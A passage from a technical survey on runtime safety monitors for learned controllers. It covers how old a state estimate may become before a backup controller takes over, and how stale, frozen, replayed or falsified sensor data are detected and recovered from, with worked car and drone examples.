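On an unreliable radio link, measurements go missing at random, so the error repeatedly grows and shrinks. Sinopoli and colleagues assumed that each measurement arrives with probability λ, independently of the others, and calculated how large λ must be to stop the average error variance from growing without limit.

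For a single unstable state variable, the condition is:

λ > 1 − 1/a²

Each measurement is missed with probability 1 − λ, and each miss multiplies the variance by a². A gap of k misses contributes roughly ((1 − λ)a²)^k to the average variance. The sum of these contributions is finite only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, which gives the condition above. For a = 1.2, the threshold for λ, the arrival rate, is about 0.31, so the average variance stays bounded even if two-thirds of the measurements are missed. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a = −1.25, which has a threshold of 0.36. Raising the arrival rate from just below the threshold to just above it reduced the error by about three orders of magnitude.

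With several state variables, the same formula, using the largest growth factor, gives only a minimum for the threshold. Park and Sahai's *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* attributes the gap between this minimum and the true threshold to systems whose motions repeat in step with the sampling. If certain measurements are lost, the rest may not be enough to tell those motions apart. Taking measurements at slightly irregular times makes the formula exact again.

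Even if the average error variance is bounded, a single long gap between measurements can be unsafe. Suppose a = 1.2, half the measurements arrive, and the disturbance and sensor noise each have a variance of 0.01. Sinopoli and colleagues' formulas give a long-run average error variance between 0.036 and 0.058, or a standard deviation of 0.19 to 0.24. But if the sensor takes 20 measurements per second, ten or more in a row go missing about once every 100 seconds. By the tenth miss, the standard deviation is between 0.9 and 1.1. If the monitor has to make a decision at that point, its estimate will have that much error.

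An unbounded average can be misleading too. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that the error variance settles into a stable distribution at any arrival rate above zero, even where its average is infinite because of rare, extremely long gaps between measurements. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the arrival rate needed to keep the average bounded also depends on whether one averages the squared error or the absolute error. A missed measurement multiplies the squared error by a² but the absolute error only by a, so by the same reasoning the average absolute error needs an arrival rate of only 1 − 1/a, or 0.17 for a = 1.2. A monitor's designer therefore needs the probability that the error exceeds the safety margin, which neither average gives.

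Real losses also tend to happen in a row, because a tunnel or a failed radio blocks every measurement for a while. Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent losses may not hold in a real sensor network. If 99% of measurements arrive over an hour, the missing 1% could be scattered single losses that hardly affect the estimate, or one gap of 36 seconds.

### If the motion model is wrong or learned

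All these calculations depend on a model of how the machine moves. Suppose a filter uses a = 1.2 but the true value is 1.3. The last estimate, 1, was exactly right, and no command is acting on the machine. After five missed measurements, the filter predicts a state of 1.2⁵ = 2.49, while the true state, ignoring disturbances, is 1.3⁵ = 3.71. The error of 1.22 is almost three times the standard deviation of 0.42 that the filter calculates. Measurements correct most of this kind of error at every step when they arrive, but nothing corrects it during a gap. The filter's calculated uncertainty does not include it.

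A guaranteed bound can allow for a wrong model if w is large enough to cover the model's error as well as outside disturbances. Breeden and colleagues define w this way. But engineers have to choose w in advance, and an effect they forgot can take up all of it. If the car's model assumes a level road, a 5% downhill slope makes the predicted acceleration wrong by about 0.5 m/s². That equals w in the earlier example, so there is no allowance left for wind.

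Inertial navigation avoids some of this problem because its sensors directly measure the slope's effect on the car. It relies instead on a model of those sensors, which can become inaccurate if sensor bias changes with temperature.

A learned model makes w harder to establish. *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Sweatland, Patil and Dixon, 2024) uses a neural network that learns a machine's dynamics while measurements are arriving. When the measurements stop, the network stops learning and predicts the state from the last accurate value. The prediction error then obeys the same inequality as the guaranteed bound, with e_0 = 0 and the network's largest modelling error in place of w. This error can still grow exponentially, even though the network may predict much better than a crude hand-written model.

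The proof assumes that engineers know upper limits on the modelling error and on how sharply the learned dynamics can change. Neural network theory guarantees that some set of weights can closely approximate the dynamics within a bounded region of states, but it does not give the error of the network that training produced. Tests can find the largest error among the states that engineers try, but the error may be larger elsewhere. A long gap between measurements makes the machine more likely to reach a state that neither the training nor the tests included.

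## How old may the estimate be before the monitor must act?

The monitor must act early enough that every state consistent with its last measurement is still recoverable when the backup controller's command takes effect. The staleness limit is the greatest age of the estimate that meets this requirement. It depends on the machine's position and speed as well as on the sensor. For the same car and radar, the limit can be over four seconds at low speed on a clear road and zero near an obstacle.

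### From permitted error to permitted age

Suppose the machine can tolerate an error of m in its state estimate. If the predicted state is 1 metre inside the recoverable set, for example, m is 1 metre. The guaranteed error bound must not exceed m at the moment when the backup controller's command takes effect. If that moment comes a time T after the last measurement, the condition is:

(e_0 + w/L)·exp(LT) − w/L ≤ m

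Here e_0 is the error at the last measurement, w is the largest disturbance and L is the Lipschitz constant, as before. Adding w/L to both sides, dividing by e_0 + w/L and taking the logarithm gives:

T ≤ (1/L)·ln((m + w/L)/(e_0 + w/L))

T includes the handoff latency, so the staleness limit is the right-hand side minus that latency.

With L = 1 per second, w = 0.5, e_0 = 0.1 and m = 1, T is at most 0.92 seconds. A handoff latency of 0.3 seconds leaves a staleness limit of 0.62 seconds. Doubling the permitted error m to 2 raises T only to 1.43 seconds, and doubling it again raises T to 2.01 seconds. Doubling m never adds more than 0.69 seconds, because the error grows exponentially.

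With m = 1, halving the sensor error would raise T from 0.92 to 1.00 seconds, while halving the disturbance, perhaps with a better motion model, would raise it to 1.27 seconds.

The formula treats m as fixed, but m usually shrinks during the gap because the machine keeps moving towards the edge of its recoverable set. The monitor therefore has to use the value m will have when the backup controller's command takes effect. A monitor that can compute reachable sets doesn't need m, because it can start the calculation from all the states that fit the last measurement.

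### A car 60 metres from an obstacle

Suppose a car's radar measures 60 metres to a stationary obstacle, with an error of at most 0.5 metres, and then stops working. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, the backup controller can brake at 6 m/s², and the handoff latency is 0.3 seconds. (With current and exact data, this car could wait until it was 41.5 metres from the obstacle.)

In the worst case, the obstacle was only 59.5 metres away and the learned controller has accelerated at 2 m/s² ever since. When the brakes take effect, T seconds after the measurement:

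- The car has covered 20T + T² metres.
- Its speed is 20 + 2T metres per second.
- It needs another (20 + 2T)²/12 metres to stop.

The two distances together must not exceed 59.5 metres:

20T + T² + (20 + 2T)²/12 ≤ 59.5

Expanding the square and multiplying everything by ¾ turns this into T² + 20T ≤ 19.625, so T ≤ √119.625 − 10, or about 0.94 seconds. Subtracting the latency leaves a maximum age of about 0.64 seconds for the estimate.

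The same steps work for any speed v, braking strength b, acceleration a and worst-case distance d:

T ≤ (√(v² + a(2bd − v²)/(a + b)) − v)/a

Now suppose a limiter outside the learned controller blocks all commanded acceleration while no data are arriving. Only unmodelled effects remain, such as a slope or a tailwind, and they can accelerate the car by at most 0.5 m/s². With a = 0.5, T rises to 1.19 seconds and the permitted age to about 0.89 seconds. The limiter gains a quarter of a second without any improvement to the sensor or the brakes. (The figure of 0.64 seconds takes 2 m/s² as the limit on acceleration from all causes. If the slope and wind could add their 0.5 m/s² on top, the permitted age would be 0.58 seconds.)

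Both figures assume that every measurement stops. If only the radar fails, the wheel sensors still measure how far the car has travelled, so the monitor no longer has to assume that the learned controller has been accelerating. If the car has held 20 m/s and the wheel sensors have no error, the monitor can wait about 0.90 seconds.

Subtracting the whole latency can also be too cautious. When the age of the estimate triggers the handoff, the monitor only has to check a clock, not wait for a sensor reading. In the earlier table of delays, only 210 of the 300 milliseconds come after the monitor starts its check. Subtracting 210 milliseconds instead of 300 would raise the permitted age from 0.64 to 0.73 seconds.

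### Why a fixed timeout is wrong at other speeds and distances

Repeating the calculation for other measurements, with acceleration of up to 2 m/s², gives these permitted ages in seconds:

| Speed | Obstacle measured at 40 m | At 60 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.66 | 2.66 | 4.36 |
| 20 m/s | none | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| 30 m/s | none | none | 0.30 |

"None" means that even a new measurement would already be too late for a guaranteed stop.

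A timeout fixed at 0.64 seconds would be right for one cell of the table. At 10 m/s and 100 metres, the backup controller would take over 3.7 seconds earlier than necessary. At 30 m/s and 100 metres, it would take over too late. In the worst case, the car would have 14 metres less than it needed to stop and would hit the obstacle at 13 m/s (47 km/h).

A fixed timeout can be safe if the designer enlarges the trigger set to allow for it. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds at 20 m/s, the monitor must take over whenever the newest measurement puts the obstacle closer than 56 metres. With fresh data and the same sensor error, 42 metres would be enough. The car therefore always gives up 14 metres of operating range to cover measurement gaps that may be rare. A monitor that calculates the timeout from the current speed and distance gives up that range only during a gap, but it has more to compute and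 more that can go wrong. Many working systems use fixed timeouts despite the lost range.

### Allowing for the time between samples

The same problem arises on a smaller scale between readings. Designers usually set a maximum interval between readings in advance and build a margin for it into the safety condition.

*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) defines two margins. The controller margin is the amount taken off the limit on how fast the machine may approach the edge of the set it must stay in. The physical margin is the distance inside that edge at which the machine must stop approaching it.

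Their best margins come from the curvature of the safety function h. Between samples, the command stays constant, but the rate at which h falls can increase. If this rate can grow by at most η per second, the extra fall over an interval T is at most ½ηT². The condition lets h fall at a rate of at most γh/T − ½ηT, where the designer chooses γ between 0 and 1. The controller margin is therefore ½ηT, and the physical margin, measured in units of h, is ½ηT²/γ.

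For the braking car, h = 12d − v² and η = 32. With γ = 1 and T = 0.3 seconds, the condition allows the learned controller to accelerate at 2 m/s² until the obstacle is 41.45 metres away, the same distance the direct calculation gave. The physical margin is 12 centimetres, which is how much too close the simplest switching rule came. Doubling the interval to 0.6 seconds doubles the controller margin and quadruples the physical margin to 48 centimetres. The physical margins of the earlier methods grew only in proportion to T, so they are larger than this one at the short intervals that controllers normally use.

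These margins assume an exact reading at every interval. A single missed reading doubles the interval, so a designer who wants to tolerate one has to use margins for 2T throughout.

The calculation can also run the other way, from a safety requirement to the longest permitted interval. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, modify the controller so that it pushes the machine away from the edge of the safe set. The machine then stays in the original set if the sampling time is less than:

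μ/(B(εK + M))

Here μ is the least effect the controls have on h near the edge, and B is the fastest the state can change. K and M measure how sharply the controller's command and the effect of the controls, respectively, vary with the state. A smaller ε means a stronger push, which helps only up to a point because it can also make the machine move faster and so raise B.

Bahati and colleagues consider this kind of bound conservative, partly because it assumes that the state always moves away from the last sample as fast as possible. They also say its constants are hard to find in practice. They propose event-triggered control instead, where the controller updates its command when the safety condition is about to fail. In their simulation, a car tries to drive at 22 m/s behind another travelling at 13.89 m/s. With slow sampling, the car came closer than the required following distance. Event-triggered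 control maintained that distance with fewer updates than fast periodic sampling.

Event-triggered control reduces the number of control updates, but it can't replace a staleness limit. It needs ongoing measurements of the current state to detect when the condition is about to fail, so it doesn't help when those measurements stop.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, NASA researchers Slagel, White and colleagues found similar limits while proving drone designs safe with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They allow the monitor to check the state only once every τ seconds. In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. The proof required τ ≤ (V_max − V_min)/A, the time the follower takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest at deceleration A. They report discovering this limit on the sampling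 interval during the proof. But the switching distance printed for this example gets shorter as τ gets longer, which looks like a misprint, so the condition by itself is a poor guide to how often a real drone should check.

Another of their examples is more useful. Two drones fly towards each other, and the backup controller moves one of them sideways by the required separation D. With a sideways acceleration of A, this takes √(2D/A) seconds. The learned controller may stay in charge only while the distance between the drones is more than:

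D + 2V_max·(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 10 metres, A = 5 m/s² and a top speed of 15 m/s, the threshold is 70 metres plus 30 metres for every second of τ, the time between checks. Checking every half second instead of continuously therefore adds 15 metres to the threshold. The proof also requires τ to be less than √(2D/A), which is 2 seconds here. The formula treats each check as exact and immediate, so in a real drone τ would also have to include the age of the data.

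### When a neural network predicts the state

Sweatland and colleagues derive the maximum time a machine can go without measurements when a neural network learns its dynamics during operation. As the error bound grows during a gap in measurements, their controller adds it to the safety constraint, which keeps the machine further from the edge of the safe set. The designer chooses the largest allowable offset between the safe set and the region where the machine may still operate. The maximum time is how long the error bound takes to produce that offset.

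Writing w for the network's largest modelling error, their bound on the prediction error after time t is:

√(c·(exp(λt) − 1)), where λ = 2L + w and c = 2w/λ

If the permitted prediction error is R, setting the bound equal to R and solving for t gives:

t = (1/λ)·ln(1 + R²/c)

R is the designer's offset minus deductions for the modelling error and the machine's speed, rescaled into units of prediction error. If the deductions equal or exceed the offset, R is zero or negative and no gap is permitted. The formula contains only R², which is the same whether R is positive or negative, so the monitor has to check separately that R is positive.

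The paper gives the logarithm as ln((R² + 1)/c), which does not appear to follow from its error bound. If R = 0, no prediction error is allowed and the time should be zero, but the printed formula gives a positive time whenever c is less than 1. For example, if L = 1 and w = 0.5, then λ = 2.5 and c = 0.4. With R = 1, the corrected formula gives 0.50 seconds and the printed one gives 0.64 seconds. An engineer who used the printed formula could let the machine run for too long.

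The error bound is itself cautious. For the same values and e_0 = 0, the general formula at the start of this section permits 1.10 seconds. That formula also covers the prediction error, so a designer could use the longer time.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation with two state variables and a diamond-shaped safe set. The desired path was a growing spiral that eventually left the set, so the controller had to stop following it. The simulation removed all measurements for one second, twice in each 20-second run. The researchers repeated this 50 times on each of three desired paths, with random starting points, network weights and gap times. With this method, the machine never left the safe set. With a comparison controller that estimated the current disturbance but had no model for prediction, it spent an average of 0.36 seconds outside the set, or 18% of the time without measurements.

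The results support predicting with a learned model and tightening the constraint as the estimate ages. They are weaker evidence for the time limit, because Sweatland and colleagues give no value for it in this simulation, so one second could have been well within the limit or beyond it.

### Time to recover between gaps

Limiting the length of each measurement gap may not be enough if gaps come close together. In *Funnel control of linear systems with arbitrary relative degree under output measurement losses*, Berger and Lanza (2022) also require measurements to be available for a minimum time between gaps.

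Funnel control keeps a machine's measured output within a band around a desired path. The band usually starts wide and narrows over time, like a funnel. Berger and Lanza's controller sets its command to zero when measurements stop, and restarts with a new wide funnel around the path when measurements resume.

Some machines have internal motions that the sensor does not measure directly. In Berger and Lanza's example, a 1-kilogram mass slides on a ramp mounted on a 4-kilogram car, held by a spring and a damper. The sensor measures only the horizontal position of the mass. During a gap the whole system drifts, which disturbs the internal motion. If the next gap begins before that disturbance has died away, the two disturbances can add up. For machines with no such internal motion, the proof allows gaps of any length, as long as they have some upper limit.

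For the mass and car, the proof permits gaps of at most 0.0501 seconds, with at least 18.8 seconds of measurements between them, so the sensor would have to work more than 99.7% of the time. In another simulation, the controller also coped with 2-second gaps, 40 times longer than the proof allows, with only 3 seconds of measurements between them. Berger and Lanza conclude that their conditions are worst-case estimates and need improvement. But one successful simulation doesn't show that 2-second gaps are safe, and the true limit could lie anywhere between the two figures or beyond them.

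The guarantee is also weaker than a fallback monitor needs. It keeps the output inside the funnel while measurements are available, but during a gap it ensures only that the output stays finite, so a car could hit something in that time. The need for a recovery period does carry over to a monitor. If one new measurement doesn't bring every error back to its starting value e_0, the monitor can't restart its full staleness limit as soon as that measurement arrives. In the car example, a new radar reading corrects the distance immediately, but an estimate of the slope or of a sensor's bias may need several seconds of data.

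### Counting down the time that remains

An estimate's age means little without a limit to compare it with. Ahmed and colleagues define this limit as the expiration time, the number of time steps before the estimate's mean-squared error exceeds a tolerance. They propose a measure called residual validity, which is the expiration time minus the estimate's age, or the number of steps left.

In the earlier Kalman filter example, the initial variance and the disturbance variance are both 0.01. Suppose the tolerance is 0.09. If the machine multiplies errors by 1.2 at each step, the variance first exceeds the tolerance at step four. If the machine leaves errors unchanged, this happens at step nine. After two missed measurements, the residual validity is therefore two steps in the first case and seven in the second, even though the estimates are the same age.

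Ahmed and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the most economical policy is to send a new measurement exactly when the residual validity reaches one step. This policy suits a sensor with a small battery, but it leaves no margin for a lost message, and the proof assumes that every message arrives. A monitor would have to start the handoff earlier, while the residual validity was still longer than the handoff latency.

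For machines without a simple formula for the expiration time, it can be estimated from simulations. In the pole-balancing simulation described earlier, the learned controller was given the same old observation at every step, and the expiration time was the number of steps until its reward dropped by more than a set amount. With that amount fixed, the expiration time ranged from one step to more than ten, depending on the cart's state and the measurement noise. A single timeout short enough for the worst of these states would have rejected observations in the others for most of the time they were still usable.

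Residual validity does not guarantee safety, because the mean-squared error is only an average. On the cart, the measure depends on a drop in reward, and a neural network has to predict it. To use the same countdown for safety, an engineer would replace the average error with a guaranteed bound and the reward with recoverability. The countdown would then equal the staleness limit minus the estimate's current age.

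### When two states look the same

A more sophisticated monitor might seem able to keep the learned controller in charge for longer on the same old data. There is a limit to this, whatever method the monitor uses. Wan and colleagues consider two possible states that need opposite decisions but produce similar observations. They show, in a paper still marked as a draft, that:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

- **α** is the monitor's risk of error, the highest probability that it approves a set of commands containing an unsafe one.
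- **β** is the monitor's lack of usefulness. In the state where the learned controller could safely continue, the monitor allows this with a probability of 1 − β.
- **δ** measures how well the observations distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event the monitor could observe. If the states always look identical, δ is 0, and if a perfect test could tell them apart, δ is 1.

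In the dangerous state, the monitor may let the learned controller continue with probability at most α. Observations in the safe state are so similar to those in the dangerous state that the probability of continuing there can be at most δ higher. That probability is the monitor's usefulness, 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ, or equivalently α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, usefulness is at most 0.11, so the monitor must stop the learned controller in at least 89% of the cases where it could safely have continued. A designer can raise usefulness only by accepting more risk or obtaining better information. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this idea is old for states that look identical to the monitor. They quantify it for states that the monitor can partly tell apart.

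They don't apply the result to stale data, but it seems to imply that δ falls as the estimate ages. Take two cars travelling at 20 m/s, one 42.5 metres from an obstacle and the other 40.5 metres. The learned controller in the first can safely accelerate at 2 m/s² for now, but the second car has already passed the last safe moment to act, at 41.5 metres. If the distance estimate has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, δ is about 0.95, and the inequality hardly restricts the monitor. If a gap in the data raises the standard deviation to 4 metres, δ falls to about 0.20. With a standard deviation of 8 metres, δ is about 0.10, and a monitor with α = 0.01 could let the first car continue at most 11% of the time.

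The inequality applies only if the two states need opposite decisions, and at a lower speed they may not. At 19 m/s, the last safe point is at 37.8 metres, so both cars could continue and the monitor would not need to tell them apart.

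## How does the monitor find out that its estimate is stale?

The monitor has to combine several checks, because each one misses some kinds of stale data. Time stamps and message counts detect data that arrive late or not at all, but not a sensor that keeps sending the same old value. To detect that, the monitor also has to test whether new readings agree with its predictions. The estimate keeps getting older while that test runs.

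A machine without these checks can run on old data while everything appears normal. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance. If an out-of-date map shows a clear aisle, the robot's low-level controller may treat the map as valid and carry out the command without any component reporting an error.

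### Time stamps and sequence numbers

The sensor should time-stamp each measurement when it takes it. If the computer adds the stamp on arrival, the stamp doesn't account for the network delay. Suppose a congested network delays a radar reading by 200 milliseconds. An arrival stamp makes the reading look new, although a car at 20 m/s has moved 4 metres since the radar took it.

Timestamps from the sensor are useful only if its clock agrees with the monitor's. If the sensor's clock is 100 milliseconds ahead, a reading that is 150 milliseconds old appears only 50 milliseconds old. If the clock is behind, readings look older than they are and cause unnecessary handoffs. A designer who knows the clocks never differ by more than 10 milliseconds can add 10 milliseconds to every age. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery*, acknowledge that clock error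 matters in general but assume it is small and leave it out of their analysis.

A sequence number goes up by one with each message. If the numbers jump from 41 to 44, two messages are missing, and if a number repeats, the message is a duplicate. But sequence numbers don't measure a message's age. If the network delays every message by half a second, the numbers still arrive in order.

*VeraRAN* (Hou and Yang, 2026) combines several checks for mobile phone networks, where software must confirm that one command has taken effect before it sends the next. It accepts a confirmation only if the message falls within the plan's period of validity, is younger than the maximum age for its type, and has the right version and epoch number. The epoch number changes whenever the system restarts, so messages from before a restart fail the check. Without a valid confirmation, the next command stays blocked.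 Waiting is often acceptable in a phone network but not in a car approaching an obstacle, so in a car a failed check has to start a handoff.

### Heartbeats, watchdog timers and frozen sensors

If a sensor goes silent, the monitor has no new timestamp or sequence number to check. A watchdog timer can detect the silence. It counts down, restarts whenever a message arrives, and raises an alarm if it reaches zero. The message may be a measurement or a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component sends while it is running.

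The timer has to run longer than the normal interval between messages. If a radar sends a reading every 50 milliseconds, a watchdog timer set to 120 milliseconds tolerates one lost message, but takes 120 milliseconds from the last message to detect that the radar has stopped.

A frozen sensor passes all of these checks because it keeps sending its last value with a new time stamp and the next sequence number. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes checks on sensor data and system health as lightweight and concludes that no single monitoring method detects every failure.

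The monitor can test for a frozen sensor by counting identical readings. Real measurements usually scatter a little, so twenty identical values in a row are suspicious. The test doesn't work if the sensor rounds its output. A radar that rounds to the nearest half metre will correctly repeat the same value whenever the distance is steady.

### Comparing readings with predictions

The estimator predicts each measurement before it arrives, so the monitor can compare the two. If the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the sensor error 0.5 metres, the difference between prediction and measurement should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 metres. A common rule is to flag any reading that differs from the prediction by more than three standard deviations, which is about 3.4 metres here.

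With Gaussian errors, about one correct reading in 370 fails this test, so a sensor that takes 20 readings per second would cause a false alarm about every 19 seconds. If the monitor waits for three failures in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one a month, but detection takes at least another 100 milliseconds.

This test can catch a frozen radar if the predicted distance is changing. At 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the true distance falls by a metre between readings, and the frozen value soon disagrees with the prediction. But if the car is following another at a steady 30 metres, a radar frozen at 30 metres agrees with the prediction. When the car in front brakes, the radar still gives 30 metres and the test still passes. Only a second source of information can reveal this fault. A sensor that drifts slowly can also pass, because the filter moves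 its estimate a little towards each reading, which keeps the next difference small.

The monitor can also set a limit on the standard deviation that the filter calculates for its own estimate. This catches ordinary gaps, but not errors in the filter's motion model. In the earlier example of a filter with the wrong growth factor, a limit of 0.5 would have let through an estimate that was wrong by 1.22. A frozen sensor also makes the calculated standard deviation too small, because the filter treats every repeated value as new evidence.

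An overconfident filter can also reject good measurements. Suppose it calculates a standard deviation of 0.1 metres for a prediction that is really 2 metres off. The three-standard-deviation limit is then only 1.5 metres, and more than 80% of correct readings fail the test. If the estimator discards those readings, it continues from its wrong prediction even though the sensor is working. When readings and predictions keep disagreeing, the monitor therefore has to treat its estimate as unreliable too, rather than assume that the sensor is at fault.

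### Adding the detection delay to the age

When a test detects a fault, the readings that arrived just before the alarm may already have been wrong. The monitor must therefore count the estimate's age from the last good measurement, so that the age includes the whole detection delay.

Take the car from the last section, which is travelling at 20 m/s when its radar measures 60 metres to an obstacle. The staleness limit was 0.64 seconds. Now suppose the radar freezes and the test needs 400 milliseconds to detect it:

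- **0 ms:** The radar takes its last real measurement.
- **50 ms:** It sends the same value again with a new time stamp, and continues to do so.
- **400 ms:** The test raises an alarm.
- **640 ms:** The staleness limit expires, so the monitor must have started the handoff.
- **940 ms:** The brakes must be taking effect.

At the alarm, the newest time stamp is at most 50 milliseconds old, but the newest real measurement is 400 milliseconds old, so the monitor has 240 milliseconds left. If it counted from the alarm instead of from that measurement, it would wait until the measurement was 1,040 milliseconds old. In the worst case, the car would then have 12 metres less than it needed to stop and would hit the obstacle at 12 m/s (43 km/h).

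If the last real measurement was 50 metres, the staleness limit is only 0.29 seconds, so the car may be beyond recovery before the alarm. To rule this out, the monitor must always assume that the radar may have frozen 400 milliseconds ago. At 20 m/s, it must then take over at a measured distance of 53 metres, even when the radar is working. If it could detect the fault immediately, it could wait until 42 metres.

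This calculation must use the longest possible detection delay, not the average. For a fault that the test can't detect, such as a radar reading frozen at a steady following distance, the delay has no upper limit.

Some detection methods are far too slow for a car. Kong and colleagues cite one that compares sensors over a window of 100 seconds. The estimator can also add its own delay. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* points out that an estimator using a window of L samples determines the state as it was L − 1 steps earlier. With ten samples taken 50 milliseconds apart, the delay is 450 milliseconds, which the switching rule must also allow for.

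### When the monitor shares a sensor with the learned controller

If the learned controller and the monitor use the same camera, low sun can blind both at once. The monitor then approves a dangerous command because its estimate of the road contains the same error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two different programs can also fail together if they use the same estimator, and *Towards Safe World Models* warns of the same problem when learned models share internal representations or training data.

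A small proportion of shared faults can greatly reduce the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose each of two sensors fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects both sensors, both fail about once in a million hours, or 100 times as often.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a Collins Aerospace design for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the position of the runway's centreline. Three monitors separately estimate how far the aircraft is from that line:

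- The **GPS monitor** integrates the velocity from satellite navigation. It is the preferred source.
- The **computer-vision monitor** finds the line with conventional image processing. The system uses it if GPS is unavailable or has a larger error.
- The **inertial monitor** integrates acceleration, starting from the best GPS or vision estimate. The system uses it only if both of the others are unavailable.

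The system can slow the aircraft or stop it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitor's uncertainty time to fall, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

The design is more robust than a single camera check, but its monitors aren't fully independent. The vision monitor uses different software from the neural network, but both need camera images, so glare could affect both. The system uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position. An undetected camera error could therefore spread to the GPS monitor, and could reach the inertial monitor through either the vision or the GPS monitor.

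In a demonstration, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows the design can handle a badly trained network while the sensors are working. A test of common-cause failure would have to disable the camera or give it misleading images. Cofer's slides report no such test and no failure rates.

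### Replayed messages and authentication

An attacker may also interfere with the data. To protect against forged messages, the sensor sends each message with a message authentication code, a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The monitor repeats the computation with the same key and rejects the message if the results differ.

The code alone doesn't stop a replay, because a recorded message still has a valid code. The sensor has to include the time stamp and sequence number when it computes the code, so that nobody can change them without the key. The monitor then rejects any message whose sequence number is not higher than that of the last message it accepted. If the numbering starts again after a restart, an epoch number like Hou and Yang's lets the monitor reject messages from before the restart.

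If somebody delays a message, its sequence number is still new to the monitor, so the number doesn't reveal the delay. The time stamp does, provided that the sensor's and monitor's clocks agree. To avoid relying on the sensor's clock, the monitor can send the sensor a random number and require that number in the reply. If the sensor takes the measurement after receiving the request, and the reply arrives within 30 milliseconds of the request by the monitor's clock, the measurement is at most 30 milliseconds old on arrival. This requires an extra message for each reading.

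None of these checks guarantees that a reading is correct. A frozen radar can attach a valid code and a new time stamp to its old value, and a dirty camera can correctly sign a useless image. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* notes that an authenticated device on a network may still send misleading data. It proves that, with noise-free measurements, a monitor can guarantee safety only if enough trustworthy measurements remain to show which side of the safety boundary the machine is on.

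### Starting again from an old checkpoint

After an alarm, the backup controller needs an estimate that contains no false readings. Kong and colleagues keep one by storing recent estimates and commands in a sliding window as long as the detection delay. They trust an estimate only once it has left the window without an alarm, and the newest trusted estimate is the checkpoint.

If an alarm goes off, the estimator discards the suspect values in the window and returns to the checkpoint. It then uses a motion model and the stored commands to calculate where the machine should be now, which Kong and colleagues call rolling forward. Quantities that depend only on working sensors keep their current measured values.

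The result is a form of dead reckoning, and its error bound grows with the age of the checkpoint. If the machine can tolerate 50 steps of prediction and the detector takes 20 steps to raise an alarm, only 30 remain after the alarm. Once the bound exceeds what the machine can tolerate, Kong and colleagues' method stops controlling from predictions, and the sensor may need a reset.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on a small vehicle built with Lego motors that had to drive straight across a rough carpet. Two seconds into the run, they replaced the left wheel's speed reading with a constant high value. The controller slowed the left wheel to a stop, and without protection the vehicle kept turning. With protection, recovery began at 3 seconds, after a detection window of ten readings. The wheels returned to nearly the same speed and then slowly drifted apart. They show one run with protection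 and one without, so the test demonstrates the method but doesn't measure its reliability.

Their method gives the rolled-forward estimate to the normal controller, which may not bring the machine back in time. In *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) add a deadline and a separate recovery controller, and describe the result as a variant of Simplex. After an alarm, the system:

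1. Rolls the checkpoint forward to find every state the machine could be in now.
2. Continues the prediction until it first includes an unsafe state, and sets the deadline one step before that.
3. Searches for a series of commands that brings every possible state into a target range by the deadline, without passing through an unsafe state.

In one simulation, a vehicle's sensor began giving false readings at 4 seconds, and the alarm came at 5.6 seconds. The controller acted every 0.02 seconds, so the checkpoint was 80 steps old by then. The deadline was three steps (0.06 seconds) away. The new method calculated its commands in 0.74 milliseconds and recovered in time, while Kong and colleagues' method did not. The new method succeeded in all 15 simulated scenarios, which covered five machines and three kinds of false data. Its slowest calculation, for a quadrotor, took 11 milliseconds of a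 20-millisecond step.

A checkpoint 1.6 seconds old worked so well partly because this vehicle model is very stable. Its equation shrinks an error in the checkpoint to about two millionths of its original size in that time. The motion model was also almost perfect. In a version of the test with delayed readings, the calculated range of possible states after 1.6 seconds was about 0.0000013 m/s wide. The range would be much wider for a real vehicle on a road. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) notes that the simplest form of rolling forward assumes known dynamics and negligible noise.

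The design also needs the detector to identify when the false readings began. If the detector puts the start too late, the checkpoint may contain false data. The search in the third step may also find no solution, so the method doesn't guarantee recovery.

*Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) allows for a varying detection delay and for computation time. The new controller also keeps the machine in the target range for a while after it gets there. But recovery never starts if the detector misses the fault.

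The 2020 design assumed the worst case, in which every sensor is giving false readings. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes a system called DeLorean that identifies which sensors are affected and replaces only their readings. A drone that loses its position sensor can still use its gyroscopes, so less of its estimate has to come from the old checkpoint.

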